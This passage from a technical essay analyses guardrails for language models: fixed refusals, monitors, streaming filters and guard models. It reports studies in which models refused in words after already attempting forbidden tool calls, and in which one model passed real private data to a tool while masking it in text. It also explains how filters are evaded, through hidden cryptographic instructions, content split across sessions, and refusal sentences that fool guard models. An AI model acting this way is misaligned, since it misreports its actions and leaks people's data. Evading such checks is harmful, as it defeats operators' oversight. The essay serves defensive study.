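If the trigger fires, the text released from then on is the template.

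In symbols, with r for the template:

P(text released after the firing = r | the trigger fires) = 1

This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's own probabilities, so it holds even for a badly trained model or a new jailbreak. The operator can also check in advance that the template is harmless, which nobody can do for every reply a model might write.

However, the guarantee doesn't cover exchanges in which the trigger never fires, or text sent before it fires. It also doesn't depend on the trigger being accurate, so it would hold even if the trigger fired at random.

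### From the promise to a bound on harm

An operator mostly wants to know how often forbidden text reaches a user. Suppose that it happens in some exchange. The text may have left by a path that the software doesn't filter. If it took the filtered path, then either the trigger never fired, or it fired after the text was already out. Forbidden text can't have taken the filtered path after the firing, because only the template does. Every harmful delivery therefore falls under at least one of three cases, and the chance of harm is at most the sum of their chances:

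P(harm) ≤ m + e + b

Here m is the chance that the trigger doesn't fire, e is the chance that forbidden text gets out before it fires, and b is the chance that output leaves by an unfiltered path. All three are rates over the same set of requests for forbidden text. If m is 1%, e is 0.2% and b is 0.1%, at most m + e + b = 1.3% of these requests succeed. This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, but it may be too high because the sum counts an exchange twice if two failures occur in it.

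Harm should be rarer than m suggests, because the model may decline a request that the trigger misses. If it complied with 20% of the missed requests, the first term would fall from 1% to 0.2%. But an operator can't estimate that rate by testing the model alone, because a disguise that hides the harm from the trigger may also hide it from the model, which may then comply unusually often.

Steering needs a fourth term:

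P(harm) ≤ m + e + b + s

The new term, s, is the chance that the trigger fires and the model writes forbidden text anyway. In Bosco and Srinivasan's roleplay test, s made up nearly all of the 30% attack success rate. It can be close to zero, but an operator can only learn this by testing, and the result may not carry over to longer replies or new attacks. Under native continuation there is no override, so the risk is c, the chance that the model writes forbidden text.

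### A hundred attempts

These are chances for a single attempt, and a determined user will make more than one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that the trigger misses at least one of n attempts is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1%, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts gets past the trigger is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance at 1%, the operator would need a miss rate of about 0.01%. Repeated attempts get past a fixed refusal with an imperfect trigger in much the same way as they get past a modest bias on the model's logits.

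Real attempts aren't independent, however. A typical prompt trigger gives the same prompt the same score every time, so sending one prompt 100 times is no better than sending it once. But an attacker who finds a prompt the trigger misses can reuse it until the operator changes the trigger. Attackers also learn from each refusal and adjust the next attempt. Without any assumption about how the attempts are related, the chance of at least one miss could be anywhere between 1% and 100%, so the 63% illustrates how quickly small risks add up but isn't a forecast.

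An operator can also use an attacker's failed attempts as grounds for suspending the account. Suppose the software does this after the override fires five times. If attempts are independent and the override misses 1% of them, the chance of a miss before the suspension is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. This works only if attackers can't easily open new accounts.

### Four premises

The conditional guarantee sounds almost too obvious to fail, but it relies on some engineering. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Three of his requirements apply equally to a guardrail, and a fixed refusal adds one more:

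- The software can stop the model's text from reaching the user.
- Every output passes through the point where the override acts, which security engineers call complete mediation.
- The model can't alter the trigger or the override.
- The template is harmless after any conversation.

Control over the output is incomplete in any application that displays words as the model generates them, because software can't take back what the user has already read. Schneider gives a similar example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce this rule, because time keeps passing even after it halts the program. Holding the text until the check is complete reduces e to zero. An operator who doesn't want that delay has the guarantee only for text released after the firing.

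Complete mediation is harder to establish in a large system. A model may send output through tools, files and logs as well as the chat window, and nobody may have a full list of these paths. Engineers can at least audit the paths, because their number is limited, whereas nobody can check every possible prompt. Until they do this audit, b is unknown, and an operator has no grounds for assuming it is small.

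A probe on activations can meet the requirement that the model can't alter the trigger, even though the user's text influences what the probe reads. Bosco and Srinivasan's targeted attack stopped their detector from firing, but this only raised m and left the conditional guarantee intact. The guarantee would fail if, for example, a model working as a programming agent could edit the guardrail's configuration file.

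The same template sentence can mean different things in different conversations. For example, "I can't confirm that" might read as a hint after a question about a secret. Neutral wording solves most of this problem, but a user can still infer from a refusal that the trigger fired, and an attacker can use this to look for a prompt that the trigger misses. The operator can't avoid this in a system that sometimes answers and sometimes refuses, so any estimate of m over repeated attempts has to account for it.

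### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Schneider proved that a monitor whose only power is to stop a program can enforce nothing beyond safety properties, even with perfect control. A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens, where the bad thing can be recognised after a finite number of steps and no later step can undo it. One of his examples is a rule that forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The limit exists because the monitor has access to only one run of the program at a time and must decide at each step without information about the future.

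A monitor that can stop a model's output can enforce the rule "Never print a customer's card number." This rule is a safety property because no later text can undo a violation. "Answer every harmless question" isn't a safety property, and the monitor can't enforce it because stopping text doesn't produce a good answer. A monitor that judges each exchange separately also can't enforce a limit on the over-refusal rate, because no single exchange violates that limit. Operators therefore have to measure usefulness.

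Monitors also have trouble with rules about what a user can infer. Whether a reply reveals a secret depends on what the reply would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor can't detect that from one run. It can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on the whole subject, but this also blocks harmless text. Adding monitors never weakens the protection, because all of their rules apply at once, but it can block more harmless text too, and in the extreme case the system permits nothing.

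A monitor that can only stop the text has to decide about a reply that names dangerous ingredients before it can see whether a warning follows. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, examined monitors with more options. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add some, and an edit automaton can do both. They judged all of these by two standards:

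- Soundness: everything that the outside world observes obeys the rule.
- Transparency: a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning.

A missed detection can make a guardrail unsound, and a false alarm on a good reply makes it less transparent, so a trigger's two error rates show roughly how far it falls short of each standard. A guardrail that returned the template to every prompt would be sound but useless. Ligatti and colleagues call enforcement that ignores transparency "conservative" and point out that it can enforce any property, though often not usefully.

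Common guardrail designs correspond closely to these automata. Cutting off a reply is truncation. Replacing the rest of a reply with a template combines suppression and insertion. The template spares the user a reply that ends mid-sentence, but it can't take back any text the user has already read.

Buffering lets a monitor enforce considerably more rules. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes an edit automaton that suppresses a program's actions while making it appear that they ran, then inserts them all once the sequence turns out to be valid. For programs that always finish, such a monitor can enforce any rule that an algorithm can decide and that an empty output satisfies. Chat replies always finish, so a guardrail that holds the complete reply could, in principle, let the dangerous ingredients through only when a warning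 follows them.

The method fails for actions that need a response from outside. A monitor can't pretend to send an email and then supply the recipient's answer. This problem is common for models that use tools, because a model may need the result of one call before it can write the next.

The other condition, that an algorithm can decide whether the text obeys the rule, is harder for a guardrail to meet. Software can easily check a reply for a particular card number, but no known algorithm correctly decides for every text whether it would help someone build a weapon. The uncertainty therefore lies in m, since imposing the refusal is easy.

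### A bound that holds for every prompt

An operator can prove something about m by giving up on recognising harm in general. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider assistants with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. Their method, VALID, checks whether a reply is plausible for that purpose. It uses a general model L and a much smaller guide model G, trained only on text from the intended domain:

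1. L writes a complete reply y to the prompt x.
2. The software computes the probability that L gave to this reply and the probability that G gives to it. G never receives the prompt.
3. If the ratio of the two is small enough, the user gets the reply.
4. Otherwise L tries again, up to T times in total. If every reply fails, the system returns "Abstained".

In the terms used for guardrails, the failed test is a trigger and the abstention is a fixed refusal. A reply of N tokens passes the test if:

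log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN

The operator chooses k, the permitted excess per token. The limit grows with N because the ratio between the two models tends to grow with each token.

A short argument leads from this test to the guarantee. For the system to deliver a particular reply y on one attempt, L has to propose it, which happens with probability L(y|x), and y has to pass. It passes only if L(y|x) is at most 2^(kN) × G(y). So the chance of delivering y on that attempt is either zero or no more than this amount. With T attempts, the chance that the whole system M delivers y is at most T times as large:

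M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the bound holds for every prompt, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Suppose L gives each token of a 20-token reply a probability of 0.1, so the whole reply has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. Let k be 2 and T be 1. If the reply is on topic, G might give each token 0.05. The bound is then about 10⁻¹⁴, which is above 10⁻²⁰, so the reply passes. If the reply is off topic and G gives each token only 0.01, the bound is about 10⁻²⁸, which is below 10⁻²⁰, so the reply fails. If an attacker found a prompt that made L much more likely to write the off-topic reply, the reply would fail by a wider margin.

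Emde and colleagues tested the method on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. With k set so that the test rejected 10% of text from the intended domain, the bound was below 10⁻¹⁰ for 95% of the off-topic samples in all three domains. Any particular long reply is improbable, as the 10⁻²⁰ in the example shows, so a comparison with the unprotected model is more informative. For 99% of the off-topic samples in the medical test, the bound was at least six orders of magnitude below L's probability of producing the same text after an ordinary prompt. The median difference was 24 orders of magnitude.

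With tighter bounds, the system gives fewer useful answers. The medical system used Llama 3 8B, which scored 73.4% on a standard set of medical questions without the test. The score fell to 66.7% when the bound had to be no higher than 10⁻⁵ for every off-topic sample, and to 47.7% when the limit was 10⁻¹⁰.

The theorem is sound, but an operator could easily read too much into it, for several reasons.

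The guarantee limits the chance of each forbidden reply separately. Emde and colleagues imagine a system that handles ten requests a second and whose operator would accept one off-topic response a year, and they suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹. Over some 315 million requests a year, any one response would then be expected to appear less than once. But the same forbidden answer can be phrased in many ways, and if a thousand phrasings each had a chance of 10⁻⁹, about 315 would be expected in a year. Limiting the chance of all forbidden replies together would require adding up the individual bounds, which the researchers describe as intractable because the set is enormous and hard to define. They instead estimate the worst case from a finite collection of off-topic samples, so the figure for the whole domain is not proven.

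The guide, G, also scores the reply without taking the question into account. It would give "Once a year" the same score whether someone had asked a tax assistant about tax returns or asked how often to shower, even though the answer is terrible advice in the second case.

Most importantly, a reply can be on topic and still be unsafe. A medical assistant could recommend a dangerous dose in ordinary medical language. The small guide may not distinguish between two similar sentences with opposite meanings, and Emde and colleagues say the method probably can't align a model, only "shush" it. The method suits an operator whose main worry is that people will use a tax assistant for something else, but not a general assistant, which has no narrow domain to train a guide on.

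### Why no filter on meaning can be certain

Researchers have also proved that some guarantees are impossible. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) define censorship as a function that leaves a permitted text unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as a refusal. This is the same as detect-then-refuse. They ask whether software can reliably identify forbidden texts by their meaning.

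For programs, Glukhov and colleagues draw on Rice's theorem, the result that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A filter that caught all malicious code and passed all other code would have to do this. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, so, as they acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. But antivirus developers face much the same difficulty in practice.

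Their main theorem covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation the user specifies, such as encryption, to its output. It also treats an encoded forbidden text as forbidden if the user can decode it. Any innocent-looking text then encodes a forbidden one under some transformation. A filter that receives only the output can't determine which transformation the user has in mind, if any, so it would have to block everything to be certain of stopping every forbidden text.

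Under these assumptions, the theorem rules out a miss rate of zero for a useful output filter, but it doesn't estimate how low the rate can go. For example, a soup recipe could encode instructions for building a bomb, but nearly everyone who asks for one wants to make soup, so an operator who accepts a small miss rate can let the recipe through. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that see the prompt together with the reply, or triggers that read the model's activations.

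Glukhov and colleagues describe another, more general weakness. A user can request harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. A filter that judges one exchange at a time won't block any of the pieces, because each is permitted. Schneider's analysis explains why: the forbidden result exists only across several runs, and the monitor checks each run separately.

If the model follows instructions well enough, two permitted outputs are enough to convey any text one bit at a time. Only a system with a single possible output prevents this. A system that gives the same refusal to every prompt would do so, but a useful guardrail has to let the model answer some prompts.

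A user needs some knowledge to combine the pieces. A model that prints single letters reveals nothing if the user must already know the forbidden text to put them in order. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat the problem as one of computer security and add measures such as access control and user monitoring. Their advice is reasonable for a fixed refusal too, because those measures address repeated attempts, which a filter on single exchanges can't.

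### Models built to defeat their filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to reach a broader conclusion, that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Its central proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set number of sequential steps to solve, even with many computers working in parallel.

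A program that writes text by sampling makes a series of random choices, and someone who knows the program can recover those choices from the text. Ball and colleagues replace the choices with an encrypted instruction that looks random and can be read only by solving a puzzle. Anyone who can't solve the puzzle can't distinguish the resulting prompt from an innocent one. The model has time to solve it, recover the instruction and follow it, but a filter that has to run much faster than the model doesn't.

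The result has several proven versions, which differ in their assumptions and in the filters they cover. "Polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, a usual definition of what computers can feasibly do.

| Text checked | Filters covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles, and a model built to find and follow hidden instructions |
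| Prompts | Any that run in polynomial time | A model that shares a secret key with the attacker, or has a public key that the attacker uses, together with standard cryptography |
| Replies | Any that run in polynomial time, even if slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles, a model that hides content in ordinary-looking text, and a measure of harm that counts the hidden content |

A further theorem extends the result to some filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

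These proofs show that such models can exist, but not that the models people use today behave this way. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may seem contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on Ethereum, a blockchain platform, that cost more than 60 million dollars. The precedent is a good reason not to dismiss the result, but it doesn't make the construction more likely to occur in an ordinary chat model. For that to happen, training would have to produce a mechanism for decoding hidden instructions, or someone would have to build one in.

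The result matters most to someone who has to vouch for an untrusted model but can see only its inputs and outputs, as a regulator might. The proof for prompts depends on the filter having less computing power than the model and no view of its internals. An operator who can read the activations can use a probe, which reads the results of the model's own computation. The proof doesn't directly cover probes, but that doesn't make them reliable.

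### The activation-cone argument

Some defences compare an activation at one layer with a benign reference and intervene only if the two are too far apart. The reference may be a cone, meaning all directions within a certain angle of a central one, or some other region of activation space. In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot*, Mitra (2026) claims that any such defence is "structurally blind" to attacks that move the activation inside the reference region, whether the defence checks once or at every token.

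In symbols, with h for the activation and R for the reference, the defence works like this:

intervene if alignment(h, R) < τ

If an attack moves h inside the region, the alignment is at least τ and the defence doesn't intervene. This only restates what the threshold does, and the same holds for any trigger, since every test misses the inputs that pass it. A trigger that reads ten layers instead of one still misses attacks that pass all ten checks.

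The definition can't show whether an attacker can get the activation into that region and still obtain a harmful answer, and the paper's experiments don't show it either. In a note dated November 2026, Mitra reports errors in the evaluation code and states that the empirical results, including those on prefills, are not supported. Mitra also says that the argument itself doesn't depend on the experiments. That is right for the general statement, but the proof sketch also applies the statement to prefills, and this step cites a proposition that rests on the withdrawn measurements.

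In the sketch, Mitra also treats both missed detections and failed steering as cases with no intervention. When steering fails, however, the defence does act, but in an unhelpful direction.

It also matters where the trigger reads activations, because a prefill can't change the prompt's activations, as Kwon pointed out. The argument is a good reason to test a trigger against people who know how it works, but it isn't evidence of how often they would succeed.

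### Certain and likely outcomes

If the four premises hold, an operator can count on the following:

| | What is certain | What is only likely | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | After the trigger fires, the user receives the template and no more of the model's text. | The trigger fires on a forbidden request, does so before any forbidden text leaves, and stays silent on a harmless one. | At most m + e + b |
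| Steering | After the trigger fires, the software changes the activations or token probabilities as configured. | The trigger is right, and the model refuses, keeps refusing until the end of the reply, and writes coherent text. | At most m + e + b + s |
| Native continuation | The user receives what the model wrote, without any change. | The model declines a forbidden request and answers a harmless one. | c, which depends entirely on the model and the request |

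## Gaps that remain when the trigger fires

A fixed refusal controls only what the software releases after the trigger fires. By then the user may have read part of the answer, and an agent (a model that acts through tools such as databases or email) may have completed some of the task. The refusal also stays in the conversation, where it can affect later replies and mislead other software that reads it.

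### Text already on the screen

Most chat applications stream their replies, displaying words as the model writes them. An operator who checks the text at intervals can show each new stretch immediately or hold it back until the check is complete.

Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second, four tokens make about three words, and the check itself takes no time:

| Check after every | Checks in a 300-token reply | Forbidden words shown without a buffer | Wait for the first words with a buffer |
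|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 15 | up to 15 | 0.4 seconds |
| 100 tokens | 3 | up to 75 | 2 seconds |
| 300 tokens | 1 | up to 225 | 6 seconds |

Fifteen words are rarely enough to explain anything dangerous, though they can reveal a name or a password. Seventy-five words can hold a short set of instructions. The table's figures also hold only if the first check after the forbidden passage begins catches it. If the monitor needs two checks to catch it, at intervals of 100 tokens, an unbuffered application shows up to 150 words, and even a buffered one has already released the text that passed the first check.

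Cloud providers offer filters that check text before sending it and filters that run while the text is being sent. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes a default mode in which the guardrail holds one or more chunks of the reply and checks them before sending them on. Microsoft's Azure service has a mode that returns text at once and runs the filter alongside, but Microsoft guarantees only that the filter will signal within about 1,000 characters, or roughly 170 words, of the forbidden text. Developers may accept this delay in filtering to get text faster. AI SDK's troubleshooting page *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* describes text from Azure arriving slowly and in big chunks, and passes on a fix from users, which is to switch to this mode.

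An application can also remove text it has already displayed. In early 2025, users of the Chinese company DeepSeek's chat application reported that answers on politically sensitive subjects appeared and then vanished, replaced by a short refusal. Deleting an answer removes it from the visible conversation, but users may already have read it, copied it or recorded the screen.

### Checking before release

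A buffer works only if the software checks each chunk before releasing it. Frost (2026), in *Withholding the Completing Chunk*, points out that a monitor that releases each chunk before checking it can't recall the one that completes a forbidden pattern. Frost's monitor reads each chunk before releasing or withholding it. It looks for pairs of text patterns and blocks the reply once both patterns in a pair have appeared.

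Frost's monitor records how far each pattern has matched, so it doesn't have to search the whole reply again after every chunk, which would take more work as the reply grows. Frost proves that the monitor makes the same decision as the full search at every point of release, however the software divides the text. The proof has to handle matches that disappear, as when a reply ends in the word "color" but the next chunk begins with "s".

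The monitor and the repeated search agreed on all 101,653 divided texts tested. On 16,384-character texts split into 64-character chunks, the monitor took 30.2 milliseconds and the repeated search took 96.6. With 512-character chunks, the repeated search was faster.

The proof covers only the patterns on the operator's list, and Frost makes no claim about harm in general. Even for those patterns, it guarantees only that the monitor withholds the chunk that completes a match. Suppose a pattern describes a 16-digit card number, and the number arrives in four chunks of four digits. The monitor withholds the fourth chunk, but the user already has twelve digits. To protect the whole number, the software would have to hold text back as soon as a match begins and release it only if the match fails.

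Detecting harm that depends on meaning requires a trained classifier, which needs enough text to judge. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) releases replies one sentence at a time. Its classifier checks each sentence, together with everything before it, while the model writes the next one into a hidden buffer, so users notice a delay mainly before the first sentence.

On BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers, SentGuard flagged 76.3% of the harmful replies at the first sentence, before the user would have seen any text. It flagged another 7.2% at the second sentence, after the user would have seen the first, and 6.2% at the third or fourth. After six sentences, it still hadn't flagged 6.8% of them.

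Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm. Yu and colleagues count a harmless reply as a false positive if the classifier flags it at any sentence, and SentGuard's false positive rate over five test sets was 7.41%. The rate can be much higher for a classifier built to judge complete replies. On the researchers' own test set, Llama Guard 3 8B had an F1 of 91.8 out of 100 on complete replies, but it flagged 59.4% of the harmless ones at some point when it checked them sentence by sentence. SentGuard had an advantage on that test set because the researchers had trained it on the same kind of data. Even so, an operator can't assume that a classifier's published accuracy carries over to unfinished text.

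### Predicting the rest of the reply

Harmful replies often become recognisable early. *PGuard* (2026) reports that 86.3% of the harmful replies its monitor detected crossed the threshold within the first 10% of their tokens. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a classifier that stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, typically about 7% of the way through. It withheld 87.7% of the harmful text and let about an eighth through. That test used a threshold chosen for early stops, and a stricter limit on false positives would let more through. The same percentage also means more text in a longer answer. For example, 10% of a 2,000-token answer is about 150 words.

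Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, try to stop a reply before it contains anything harmful. They estimate a probability from its first k tokens:

C_k = P(the full reply is harmful | the prompt and the model's state after k tokens)

Each training example came from interrupting a model after a few tokens and having it finish the reply 16 times. The target was the fraction of replies that a judge classed as harmful, so 12 out of 16 gave 0.75. A classifier was then trained to predict this target from the prompt and the probabilities of the 50 likeliest tokens at each step. These probabilities contain more information than the words alone, because a model that writes "Sure" may have given "Sorry" almost the same chance or almost none. The method doesn't use activations, so one classifier can monitor several models.

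Huang and colleagues tested it on Alibaba's Qwen3 8B with six kinds of jailbreak and 100 harmful prompts from each of two collections. Every defence had to decide after ten tokens. The table gives average attack success rates in percent.

| | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 53.8 | 37.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 16.7 | 2.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| ProbGuard, 0.6 billion parameters | 2.8 | 2.8 |
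| ProbGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The larger ProbGuard took 36.4 seconds for 1,000 samples, or about 0.04 seconds each, and the model writes ten tokens in 0.2 seconds. An application could therefore hold back the first ten tokens and delay the reply by only about a quarter of a second.

The classifier needs only a little text, which is consistent with Kwon's finding that the first few tokens largely settle whether a reply complies. But the comparison gives no false positive rate for harmless prompts, and a classifier that stopped every reply would have scored zero in every column. A single early check also can't stop a reply whose beginning gives no sign of what comes later.

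Other monitors keep checking as the reply grows. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) also forecasts how harmful the likely continuations are, but works from the text alone. *TrajGuard* (2026) tracks the model's activations over a sliding window of tokens. It reports an average defence rate of 95% against 12 attacks, with a false positive rate below 1.5%. The monitoring takes 5.2 milliseconds per token, about a quarter of the 20 milliseconds the model needs per token at 50 tokens a second.

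### Actions that a refusal can't undo

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a customer's medical record to an outside address. The agent opens the record and emails it, and a trigger on the reply fires only once the agent has begun to write a confirmation. The fixed refusal that the user sees comes too late to stop the email, and it is misleading because the user would naturally assume that nothing was sent.

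Models can produce the same contradiction without an override. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, gave six models mock tools in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, and requests designed to get around the models' safeguards. They counted the cases in which a model refused a request in its final text after already attempting a forbidden action.

When the system prompt encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases (79.3%) where it refused in words. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%. A system prompt with safety instructions lowered the rates to between 1.0% for Claude and 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2, but 219 such cases remained across the six models.

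The scoring was strict. In most fields, any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted as forbidden, though some of the calls may have been exploratory. Other cases are harder to excuse. For example, GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced private details with placeholders in its text but passed the real values to a tool, which a filter on the text would have missed.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, instead compared separate runs. They gave five open models harmful requests in plain chat, then matching requests with tools available. The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused in chat, and the percentage of those refused requests for which the matching request led to an unsafe tool call.

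| | Refused in chat | Unsafe call once tools were available |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75.3 | 51.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 43.5 | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.0 | 22.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3 | 13.2 |
| Command R 7B | 66.7 | 9.8 |

Llama and Qwen refused best in chat but had very different rates of unsafe calls, so a chat test is a poor guide to an agent's behaviour. Command R's low rate is less reassuring than it looks, because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe. Part of the gap between chat and agent results may come from wording, since the agent versions of the paired requests named particular tools.

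In four of the five models, activations along the refusal direction were weaker when tools were available than in chat. Using steering to restore them to their chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by preventing the model from calling any tool. Steering strong enough to stop nearly all unsafe calls also suppressed harmless tool use or damaged the text.

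The better remedy is to check each call before it runs, as a buffer checks text before release. Cartagena and Teixeira tested software that blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' output. With a neutral system prompt, the software lowered the share of exchanges that leaked private data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. It had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, so the protection came entirely from the block.

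One of Claude's recorded attempts shows why both layers matter. Claude identified the request as a jailbreak in its written reasoning, but then left the decision to the tools' own access controls and asked for four passwords and keys. The blocking software stopped those requests, which would otherwise have gone through.

A series of permitted calls can still cause harm even when each call is checked individually. If a trigger fires partway through such a series, a fixed refusal doesn't tell the user which actions the agent has completed or reverse any of them, so the application needs to report those actions and reverse the ones it can.

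### What the next turn inherits

A chat model receives the earlier conversation again at every turn, so anything the application keeps after a refusal can affect the next reply. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or to clear the history, and warns that the refusals will otherwise continue. A student who asked about bombing a test might then ask for algebra help and be refused again because the first question was still in the conversation.

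When a classifier stops a reply midway, Anthropic returns the partial text with the stop reason, a category such as "cyber" and a short explanation. A developer who saves the text without checking the stop reason would record part of a forbidden answer as an ordinary reply. If that text stays in the conversation history, it could influence the model much as a prefill does. The developer also pays for it, since Anthropic charges for output up to the refusal.

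Deleting a turn to clean the history may remove the best evidence that a user has tried something before. A monitor that sees only the cleaned conversation would treat a fifth attempt as the first. The operator can avoid this by keeping the complete record in a separate security log and giving the model only the cleaned version. Privacy rules may limit how long the operator can keep the log.

### Refusals that make harmful text look safe

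Some operators check replies with a guard model such as Llama Guard, but a refusal in the text can cause the guard to misclassify the reply. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added stock refusal sentences to harmful replies without changing the harmful content, then tested nine guard models on them. The guards' classification often changed from harmful to harmless.

The researchers tried three refusal sentences on each reply and calculated a detection failure rate:

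failure rate = (replies caught at first, but missed with at least one of the refusals) / (all harmful replies)

They also repeated the test with three neutral sentences, to separate the effect of a refusal from that of any added text. The table gives the failure rates in percent on WildGuardTest, which has 282 harmful replies, when the sentence is added at the beginning. The last column shows the effect of a repair.

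| | Refusal added | Neutral sentence added | Refusal added, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7 | 5.0 | 11.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0 | 5.7 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4 | 4.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6 | 5.3 | not repaired |
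| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9 | 3.6 | not repaired |

These rates understate the damage to the weaker guards, because the denominator includes replies the guard had already missed. WildGuard initially caught 67.4% of the harmful replies, so the added refusals undid more than half of its detections. Adding refusals affected the two Nemotron guards hardly more than adding neutral sentences did.

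The effect also occurs when the refusal comes at the end of a reply. In a second test set, these refusals produced a failure rate of 59.4% for WildGuard and 39.1% for Llama Guard 3 1B.

Training data probably explains much of this. In WildGuard's training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled harmless, so a guard can learn to treat refusal wording as proof of safety. The Nemotron guards learned from data with more varied safe replies, including warnings and offers of other help. This evidence is only suggestive, because the guards also differ in other ways and the make-up of Llama Guard's and Qwen3Guard's training data is unpublished.

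To repair the guards, Feng and colleagues permanently switched off the parts of each one most closely tied to the error, without retraining the rest. These parts made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components they examined. The average failure rate across seven guards fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and from 17.00% to 4.00% on another collection not used in the repair. The two GuardReasoner models improved least.

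Feng and colleagues say that the repair broadly preserved ordinary performance. This is true of the average F1 scores, but the kind of error changed. The repaired Llama Guard 3 1B caught 77.3% of the unmodified harmful replies, up from 64.2%, but its published scores imply that its false positive rate roughly doubled, from about 6% to 12%.

If an override stops a harmful reply midway and adds the refusal template, the saved transcript contains harmful text followed by a refusal. This can accidentally mislead a guard model that reviews the transcript later, which may pass it because of the refusal. The operator can prevent this fairly easily by having the software remove the template before the review, since its wording is fixed. Native and steered refusals have no fixed wording, so mixed replies like those in Bosco and Srinivasan's roleplay test are harder to clean up.

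### Recognisable refusals and deliberate triggering

An outsider can use a recognisable refusal to work out which component acted. Hackett and Garraghan (2026) distinguished guardrail blocks from models' own refusals with an average F1 of 98% in *Behind the Refusal*. An attacker can also deny other people a service by adding text that sets off the trigger to material their software has to process.

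Varying the wording of the refusal hides only part of the difference. Hackett and Garraghan also used response times and signals in the web traffic, so an operator would have to disguise those as well. The operator would also need to approve every version of the template in advance to stay sure that the text is harmless. Rate limits and reviews of whole accounts restrict how many attempts someone can make with the information, even if every refusal is easy to recognise.

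These measures do less against deliberate triggering, because the person who wrote the triggering text may not have an account. It helps more if the software treats a stop as an error and records the task as unfinished, instead of accepting the refusal as the result. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* recommends using the stop reason to detect refusals. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, has separate stop-reason values for a guardrail's intervention, a refusal by a streaming classifier and the normal end of a turn.

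Suppose a program is summarising 500 customer emails, and one contains text that sets off the trigger. If the program ignores the stop reason, it might save the refusal as that email's summary. Halting at any refusal would leave the remaining emails unsummarised. If the program treats the stop as an error in one item, it can set that email aside for a person and continue with the rest.

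## What users lose to a fixed refusal, and what can replace it

Even when a fixed refusal arrives on time, stops all the forbidden text and doesn't mislead other software, the user can still lose something. How much they lose depends on what they needed and what the model would have written instead. The refusal may waste only a minute for someone with an idle question, but someone in distress may take it as a rejection.

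### Five ways to answer a doubtful question

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared five ways for a chatbot to respond to a question that might have a bad motive behind it:

- A direct refusal declines in a sentence, like a short template.
- An explained refusal also gives the reason.
- A redirection declines and offers something related.
- Partial compliance gives general information without usable details, and doesn't mention that anything is missing.
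- Full compliance answers the question.

Researchers recruited 480 people in the United States. Each participant asked two questions to each of four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. The questions were neutral, and the researchers supplied the motive. For example, someone who asked how companies prevent network intrusions might be playing an IT specialist or a person planning to break in. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. For one group of participants, the chatbots fully answered the questions with harmless motives but did not fully answer those with malicious ones. For the other group, they did the reverse.

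Participants rated each of 3,840 replies on several scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages implied by the published regression.

| | Helpful | Satisfying | Transparent | Ethically appropriate | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
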